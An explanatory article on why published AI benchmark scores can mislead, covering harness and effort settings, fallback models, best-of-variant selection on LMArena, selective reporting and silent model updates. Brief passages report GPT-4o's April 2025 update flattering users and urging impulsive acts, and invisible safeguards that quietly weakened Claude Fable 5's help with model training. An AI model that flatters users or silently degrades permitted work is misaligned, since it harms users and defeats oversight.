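An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact snapshot, harness and run, and that the company had made fixes to give its "best estimate of available model performance". Such variation is a plausible explanation for the changes in the mathematics scores, which are consistent with a test of 41 problems. On a test of that size, Sol's change amounts to one problem and Fable 5.1's initial fall to four. Variation of a few points is a less plausible explanation for Astra's hallucination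 rate, which halved and then returned to exactly the original figure.

The ExploitBench change shows how hard it can be to decide which configuration counts as the product. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering going back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it didn't sell for Sol. When OpenAI restored the 5.5%, it added a note that this score was also misleading, because the benchmark imposed a 300-turn limit that customers using max effort would not face.

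OpenAI changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI's post says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it had probably just found a higher score among ARC Prize's results.

Outside researchers disagree about how suspicious the revisions are. According to TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed when they revise one. Two of Anthropic's scores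 on a health benchmark went up in the revisions, so not every change favoured Astra. OpenAI later did roughly what Chen suggested when it recorded in the system card's change log on 22 September that it had revised Astra's HealthBench values to correct a misconfiguration.

### A neutral harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. If every company brought its own harness, the score would partly measure its engineers' skill. In an extreme example reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

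OpenAI defends its own settings on the grounds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that most users of those products never encounter. A common interface may not be perfectly neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

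François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that the company didn't develop for the benchmark and that all API users can turn on. Chollet conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

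The adapter score is more useful to a customer who has already chosen Astra and wants to know what it can do. A customer choosing between Astra and Claude needs either Standard scores for both models or scores for both with their own provider's settings, but OpenAI's launch table had one score of each kind.

### Whether a customer can get the same configuration

A setting creates a mismatch to the extent that ordinary users can't get the tested configuration. This depends on whether the developer sells it, what it costs, and whether it is the default.

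Astra's 99.9% does fairly well on this test. Any developer can use retained reasoning and compaction through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. The two settings also lowered the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 runs. The 99.9% score was at high effort, but Astra still scored 98.4% at medium, the default. A Codex user probably gets something close to the system that ARC Prize tested. A developer whose software discards the reasoning after each request may get something closer to the system that scored 38.6% at medium effort, and may not realise that anything is wrong. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to move from its older Chat Completions interface to the newer one.

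Other scores in OpenAI's table are further from what customers can get. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI ran Astra without the production safeguards or the usual six-hour limit. The released Astra refuses to create even proof-of-concept attacks. The scores that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable, Anthropic's public model, on ExploitGym and one other benchmark come from Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. These scores make Fable look more capable than it is for ordinary users.

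### Tools, effort and repeated attempts

Tools can change a score as much as memory does. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. Coding agents include similar tools, but a developer who sends plain API requests has to build them.

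Reasoning effort is the easiest setting for a customer to change, and its effect depends heavily on the test. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 27.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 61.3% at medium, 65.1% at high and 67.1% at xhigh. On ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles, it scored slightly higher at medium (87.5%) than at high or xhigh (both 87.0%). A customer who sees the 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but picks low effort to save money will get less than half that score on similar puzzles, while one who picks medium will lose only about six points.

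A tester can also give the model several attempts. On SRE-Bench, which involves working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports a success rate for Astra of 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. Sol's rates were 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved far fewer, so it must have failed some tasks almost every time, and more attempts would help little with those. OpenAI used the single-attempt scores in its main table.

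In voting, the system runs the model several times and returns the most common answer, so a customer can benefit from repeated attempts without knowing which one is right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right about 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises a benchmark score only if the gains on questions the model usually gets right exceed the losses on the others. A customer can copy the method for short answers at five times the cost, but five long reports will rarely agree closely enough for a vote.

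Repeated runs don't always inflate a score. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times but scores models on single attempts, so the repeats reduce noise without giving a model extra chances to solve a task.

### Scores that include a second model

Claude Fable 5's published scores often include answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback for prompts that Anthropic's safety filter flags on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt sent through the API produced a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

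Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its index at launch, with a score of 64.9, and disclosed that it had used the fallback to Opus. The fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific ones. Anthropic had said that it occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but benchmarks probably contain more difficult science than ordinary conversations do.

Vals AI, another independent tester, published scores both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores were close on its overall index, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, however, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%. If both scores are based on the same answers, about 38 of the 93 points came from Opus 4.8.

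The higher GPQA score describes what someone using Anthropic's apps would get, although much of it came from an older model, and the lower one describes what a developer would get through the API without turning on the fallback. Neither measures how well Fable 5 alone could answer science questions, because its refusals prevent anyone outside Anthropic from finding out. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) used Anthropic's default fallback, which produced about 4% of the output tokens on the index. This makes the blended score a better description of the product, but a biologist could still get a far larger share of her answers from the fallback model than that average.

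### Rivals tested at different settings

Settings also affect the scores a developer reports for its competitors. The charts in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) label each model with its effort level. Grok 4.6 mostly appears at "high", while Claude Opus 5 appears at "max" and Fable 5 at "max, with fallback". This usually puts Grok at a disadvantage, since it also has an xhigh setting. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, Grok scored 53.0% at high effort, below Fable 5's 54.2%, but 60.0% at xhigh.

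The difference in settings doesn't always favour the rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol appears at max effort in most of the charts but at xhigh in a few, including one for computer-aided design in which Grok leads it by 40.9% to 37.1%. It is unclear whether Sol would have closed the gap at max. On some benchmarks, xAI used its own Grok Build harness for Grok and each rival's own harness for that rival. Outside firms ran most of the tests, and the card says that the results come from the final deployed snapshot unless otherwise stated. xAI also promises never to fall back silently to another model. The labels disclose most of these differences, which is more than many launch tables do.

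In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) found that the tables in four major launches in the same week mixed the developers' own runs with numbers copied from leaderboards and from each other. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie doesn't object to copying a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. He worries that developers may run a new model with the newest harness and the highest effort, then compare it with older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

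### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Even a tester with no product to sell can get a badly wrong score by choosing unsuitable settings. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and tested ten models, four of them specialised for cybersecurity. They divided each benchmark into five stages: choosing the questions, writing the prompt, running the model, extracting and marking the answer, and combining the marks. Where possible, they changed one choice while holding the rest fixed. They found 15 recurring kinds of failure, some of which moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

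Many of the largest changes came from software that prevented a model from answering. One benchmark stopped the output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was reasoning. When the researchers let it finish and marked only its answer, its score rose by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, fewer than the minimum of 16 that GPT-5.4's host accepted, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the marking software found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

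Mistakes in marking can also inflate a score. On one task, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Gemma-4 scored 100% because both were correct and the benchmark ignored unreadable answers. If unreadable answers had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%. With standardised settings, it scored 70.9%.

These are the worst cases, and several of them affected only one model. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that some of their standard settings are debatable and that they didn't test other fields.

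The effect on rankings was more widespread. Under the standard settings, nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions, all four specialised models fell three to seven places, while the general-purpose Gemma-4 rose six. A security team that bought a specialised model based on the original ranking might have chosen it for its ability to follow the benchmark's answer format.

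## Choosing the best of many tested versions

A developer can test the released weights at ordinary settings and still publish an inflated score by testing many times and reporting only the best result. Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, scores 55% on average, but single runs typically vary by about three points depending on how many of its 30 uncertain tasks it completes. If the developer makes ten full runs and publishes the highest score, it can expect to report about 59%, while a customer who repeats the test will get 55% on average.

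Scores can also mislead when a developer tests many variants of a model and releases the one that scored highest, though part of that variant's lead may be real. The best-documented example is from LMArena, the chatbot ranking involved in the Maverick affair. Companies privately tested dozens of unreleased models there in early 2025.

### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena's raw data are wins and losses against whichever opponents a model happened to meet. A plain win rate would flatter a model that met weak ones. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

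P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The software finds the chatbot strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to the site's chess-style ratings. The method can compare two chatbots that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Each rating is an estimate whose error shrinks slowly as votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error for evenly matched contests as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

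### Why the best of several ratings is too high

Suppose a developer enters N variants and gets the ratings S₁ to S_N. Singh and colleagues prove that, if N is at least 2 and the ratings vary at all,

E[max(S₁, …, S_N)] > E[Sₖ] for every variant k,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. The proof treats the ratings as independent draws from the same distribution. If one rating has a 90% chance of falling below some level, ten ratings all fall below it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The best of the ten therefore reaches that level 65% of the time, while a single rating reaches it only 10% of the time. The best of ten has the same kind of advantage at every other level, so its average must be higher.

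The inequality compares the winner's measured rating with a typical variant's. It doesn't show how much of the difference is luck, which depends on how much the variants really differ. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each gets about 1,200 votes, so the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should measure about 36 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 225/325, or 69%, of the variance in measured ratings, so on average about 25 of the 36 points are real and 11 are luck.

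More votes before the choice would shift this balance, and identical variants would make the whole lead luck:

| True spread | Votes per variant | Measurement error | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,200 | 10 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 15 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| 0 | 1,200 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

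The lucky part of the winner's lead shrinks after release, because the chance errors in new votes are unrelated to those in the old ones. If the site counted only new votes, the winner in the first row would settle about 25 points above the average variant. If it pooled 2,000 new votes with the 1,200 old ones, about 4 of the 11 lucky points would remain. The 25 real points would last, but users benefit from them only if the developer releases that variant.

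### What Singh and colleagues found

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after Cohere suspected that LMArena was showing one of its models to voters too rarely. The other five authors came from universities and a nonprofit institute.

The paper combines several sources that cover 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also ran a script that collected 5,864 contests on the site between January and March 2025. Private models appeared there under codenames such as "kronus" and "goose", and the script prompted each one for its identity. Based on their answers, 27 private models on the main leaderboard were Meta's, 10 were Google's and 7 were Amazon's. A separate leaderboard for models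 that handle images had 16 more from Meta. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. The researchers based some attributions on dozens of answers but had only one answer each for two of the Meta codenames. Models can also be wrong about their origins. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. It is also unclear whether all 27 were candidates for the same release, and a developer benefits less from luck if it chooses among five candidates for each of several products. Still, LMArena didn't dispute the count in its point-by-point reply, and its *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

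The researchers couldn't see the private variants' ratings, so they entered Cohere models of their own. In one test, they submitted the same snapshot of Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena. In the other, they submitted two variants of Aya-Vision-32B that had both been serious candidates for release. The figures after each rating are the distances to the two ends of its confidence interval:

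| Test | Higher rating | Lower rating | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical snapshots | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

Chance easily explains the first gap, of 17 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models with so few votes would differ by about 12 points on average. The second gap, of 38 points, is harder to explain by chance. The intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. Still, one pair is very little evidence about how much variants usually differ.

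*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates how a developer's best rating rises with the number of variants tested, but the preprint gives two sizes for the gain. A summary box puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. These can't both describe the same simulation, because fewer variants should produce a smaller gain. If the ratings follow a bell curve, gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 from 20 requires about 27. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version doesn't give a size. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, and the 50-point figure is the one to use.

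### How large the unfair gain is

LMArena responded to the simulation by saying that a developer would gain only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismisses the larger figures as a product of the spread the researchers assumed. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that LMArena simulated many identical entries, starting from real contest data.

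Singh and colleagues and LMArena largely agree on how much luck alone can raise the best score. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximation overestimates the gain for so few variants. An exact calculation gives about 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. The larger gains in the paper come mostly from real differences between variants. In another of its examples, the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the best of 50 variants gains about 56 points, less than a tenth of which would be luck.

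The two sides disagree about whether the real part of the gain counts as inflation. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and point out that it never disappears, however many votes come in. LMArena replied in its note that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. According to The Decoder, LMArena also said that if testing helps companies optimise for what millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing".

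LMArena has the better argument when the question is which chatbot to use. If voters preferred one variant and the company released it, the rating correctly describes what users get. The argument is weaker for judging which company builds better models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose variants were worse on average than a rival's still ranked higher, because it entered several and kept the best while the rival entered only one. An investor who compared the two ratings would partly be measuring how many variants each company had entered.

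Even a real lead on LMArena shows only that voters preferred a model's answers. Singh and colleagues tested whether a model could improve on Arena-style prompts without getting better in general. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena contests. Their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena-style prompts were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no improvement there. LMArena objected that an AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the 500 answers. The result is therefore not a reliable forecast of leaderboard ratings, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that a developer can tune a model to this style of prompt without making it more capable.

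Private testing also gives developers prompts they can use for this kind of tuning. Cohere raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by increasing its entries from one variant to three.

LMArena replied that the intervals for the two identical snapshots overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. It also complained that the researchers had left the intervals out, and the current preprint includes them. LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer can exploit noise by keeping the higher of two ratings. A gain of 11 points reflects a small difference in quality, about 51.6% of contests won instead of 50%. It can still move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, as the four models ranked between the identical snapshots suggest.

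### Whether the practice was secret or unfair

Singh and colleagues called private testing of many variants an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The rules from that time, published by LMSYS (2024), the academic group that started the site, did let a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, receive its rating privately and withdraw it at any time. But they don't mention how many variants a developer could enter, so the permission to test dozens at once was not public. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and a later version of the rules, its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does so.

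LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is fair evidence that smaller companies could get access, but not that they all knew to ask. Cohere says it didn't know others were testing several variants until it contacted the organisers in November 2024, and that it entered private variants only for the study.

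A related dispute about voting data has mostly gone away. LMArena objected to a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of activity, and put their share at 40.9%. The lower figure excluded models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose licences aren't fully open source. The current preprint counts both groups, which together account for 38.6%.

The criticism that holds up best is about disclosure. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes LMArena's first defence that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This disappointed him, because a company could follow that rule by releasing whichever variant scored highest and not disclosing the others. The rule had also been broken with Maverick, since the version scored was not the one released. Willison asked for a note beside each top model giving the number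 of variants tested and the scores of those the company didn't release. Readers could then distinguish a developer whose variants all did well from one that got a single high score in 27 attempts.

LMArena, now called Arena, has adopted part of this. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), extend this to any model that was first tested anonymously, treating its rating as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". The fresh votes correct for the part of the gain that came from luck, at least if they carry most of the weight in the rating. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the rules don't require anyone to publish how many they tried. Singh and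 colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores, which would have made the number visible.

### Hidden variants on ordinary benchmarks

On LMArena, different voters judge each variant, so the random errors in the variants' scores are nearly independent. On a benchmark with fixed questions, all the variants answer the same questions, and similar variants tend to get the same ones right or wrong. Choosing the best of 27 near-copies then inflates the reported score very little, because they all score almost the same.

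*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a developer could have secretly tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. In an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, a model has to lead its rival by at least 1.64 standard errors to pass. If the developer secretly chose the best of 27 unrelated variants, the lead would have to be about 2.9 standard errors. If the 27 variants were related, it would have to be between 2.3 and 2.8, depending on how similar they were. Choosing from 27 related variants gives a developer as much chance of a lucky score as choosing from between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

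Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to pass even the ordinary test, which makes no allowance for hidden variants. Most of these differences in rank therefore meant very little, even if the developers had behaved honestly.

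The allowance matters for the few clear leads. The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors, which passes the ordinary test easily but would fail if the developer had chosen the model from 27 moderately similar variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors, which would pass even with the allowance. Yang and Chen don't allege that any of these developers tested hidden variants. They took the number 27 from Meta's tests on LMArena.

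An outsider can't determine whether a lead came from picking the best variant by guessing how similar the variants were, because the measured similarity depends on the method. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and measured the correlation between the variants' results in three ways. It was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 when they matched the calculation to the average score that the leaderboard uses. It rose to 0.92 when they also allowed for a different choice of subjects in one of the tests. A company that doesn't publish the results for every variant can choose whichever figure makes its lead look safe.

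### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can also test one model on many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, and each model is equally likely to win any of them. If the first developer's launch table has room for eight benchmarks, it can show its model winning every row about 87% of the time. About 74% of the time, both developers could publish such a table, each using a different eight benchmarks. Every number in both tables would be correct, as in selectively reported drug trials.

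When models have real strengths and weaknesses, luck affects the published scores less, but the scores can mislead readers in a more lasting way. Customers at least get the best variant when a company tests 27 and releases the top scorer. But if the company tests one model on 20 benchmarks and publishes only eight scores, they get a model with all the weaknesses the other 12 revealed. A customer who wants a chatbot for legal work could choose one based on its mathematics and coding scores without learning that it did badly on a legal benchmark.

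It is hard to measure how often developers do this. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers may have chosen benchmarks that suited their models, but they may also have sold to different customers or built their own tests. A missing score might mean that the developer left out a bad result or that it never ran the test. Only someone with access to the developer's internal records can tell which. Outsiders can partly check by finding benchmarks that a developer reported for its previous model but not for its new one, and running them on the new model. Dropping a benchmark often has an innocent explanation, though, since developers also drop those on which every leading model now scores close to 100%.

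A developer can select among both variants and benchmarks. If it uses different variants for different benchmarks, as LeCun alleged of Llama 4, then 27 variants and 20 benchmarks give it 540 scores to choose from.

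## Changes made after the score is published

A score can be outdated a few weeks after it is published, even if the developer tested exactly the system it sells and reported the result fairly. Most people use the leading models through the provider's servers, and the provider can change the system behind a product name at any time.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model behind the name but changes how it is delivered, for example with a new system prompt. In "product drift", the provider replaces the model or removes it. In both cases, the customer keeps using the same name, and nothing in the response shows the change.

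### New weights behind an old name

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A company whose software used the name from the start received each new model without changing its code. A benchmark score listed for deepseek-chat without a date could belong to any of the ten.

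DeepSeek recorded these updates in its public release notes, so someone with a dated score can look up which model it belongs to. Google and Anthropic also tell customers that some model names will later refer to newer models. Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

A model served under the same name can behave very differently a few months later. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. They could only observe the model from outside, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or another part of the system.

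In an older comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including mathematics and code. When they put the same questions to the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8% of the time in one check and 7.0% in another, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the large differences.

### Changes around the same weights

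A provider can change a product substantially without changing the model's weights. Suppose the app for Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, sends a random 20% of questions to a smaller, cheaper model. Larch scores 55% on the benchmark and the smaller model scores 35%, so the app scores 51%. If the provider raises that share to half, the app's score falls to 45%, although neither model has changed.

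Safety filters can have a similar effect. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the system card that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They altered the prompt, adjusted the model's internal signals or added a small set of trained weights. Ready, who trains small models for a travel startup, objected that he couldn't tell a hidden restriction from an ordinary bad answer.

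Anthropic had disclosed the safeguards on release day and estimated that they affected 0.03% of developers, so this wasn't a silent update either. But a customer who got a weak answer couldn't tell whether the safeguards had caused it. Anthropic apologised two days after the release, after critics called the practice "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

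Quantization means storing a model's weights with less numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting from one to the other means rounding every weight. This cuts the memory needed for a model with 120 billion weights from about 240 gigabytes to 60. The rounding often makes little difference to an answer, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and one different word early in a long calculation can lead to a different result. Quantization creates a mismatch when the provider or a host rounds the weights after the test, but not when the developer also ran the benchmark at low precision.

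### The same name at different hosts

Customers can often buy a model from its developer or from an outside host such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. Abraham and Bucknall found that the product differs between them in several ways. By default, Azure runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. On a benchmark with questions about medicines or software attacks, the Azure version could refuse more often and score lower.

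Precision is harder to compare. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses it for each model. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, for example, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A host can also change a model by mistake. Epoch AI found that one host failed to pass on the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss.

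Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Bedrock kept Cohere's command-r-03-2024 for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. During those months, anyone checking an old score for either model had to use Bedrock's version and assume it behaved like the original.

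### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could establish a chain of custody, or evidence linking a published evaluation to the system now being served. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change records, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four that apply only to the seven hosts.

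One rater used public documents and ordinary access to the models to answer the questions, and recorded a source and a quoted passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether the rater had treated similar evidence consistently. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers also searched for counterexamples.

| What the provider does | Providers |
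|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
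| Lets an outsider trace a served response back to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

Providers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine providers describe behaviour changes version by version (Abraham and Bucknall give both numbers). Chatbot users get even less information. Mistral is the only provider that includes chatbot updates in its notes for software developers.

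OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, but the system card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its safety scores. The forty-page card gives scores for several variants, which it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor could guess from the date which snapshot was used, but if she got a different refusal rate from the published one, she couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or she had tested the wrong snapshot.

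Anthropic is the one provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Even a perfect label wouldn't prove which weights, system prompt or filter produced an answer, because the model name in a response is just text that the provider's server sends.

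Names can confuse specialists too. In one passage, Abraham and Bucknall give "claude-sonnet-4-6", which is a fixed snapshot, as an example of an alias.

The Scorecard measures disclosure, not how often models change. A provider that changed nothing for a year but kept poor records would score lower than one that adjusted its filters every week and logged each adjustment. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of a practice. Meta had the lowest total, 8 points out of 37, which may partly be because its service was behind a waiting list for some of the study. The totals also depend on one person's judgement, since the co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore the providers. The finding that nobody can trace a response to its evaluation is more reliable than the ranking, because a single counterexample would have disproved it and the researchers looked for one.

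### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

The evidence that a model's quality changes while its name stays the same comes mainly from providers' own accounts of what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

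OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within five days, ChatGPT had served the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again, all as "GPT-4o". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

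Published benchmarks would probably not have revealed the update's sycophancy. OpenAI's own tests covered mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. The new version might even have ranked higher on a leaderboard based on votes, such as LMArena's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had lacked detail.

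### Claude gets worse without new weights

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The routing fault affected up to 16% of requests, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

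A fault like this can seriously affect some users while barely changing the average score. If misrouting cut accuracy from 80% to 60% on 16% of requests, a benchmark score measured at the worst moment would fall by only about three points, and one measured before or after the fault wouldn't fall at all. Users had noticed the decline, but Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the faults internally.

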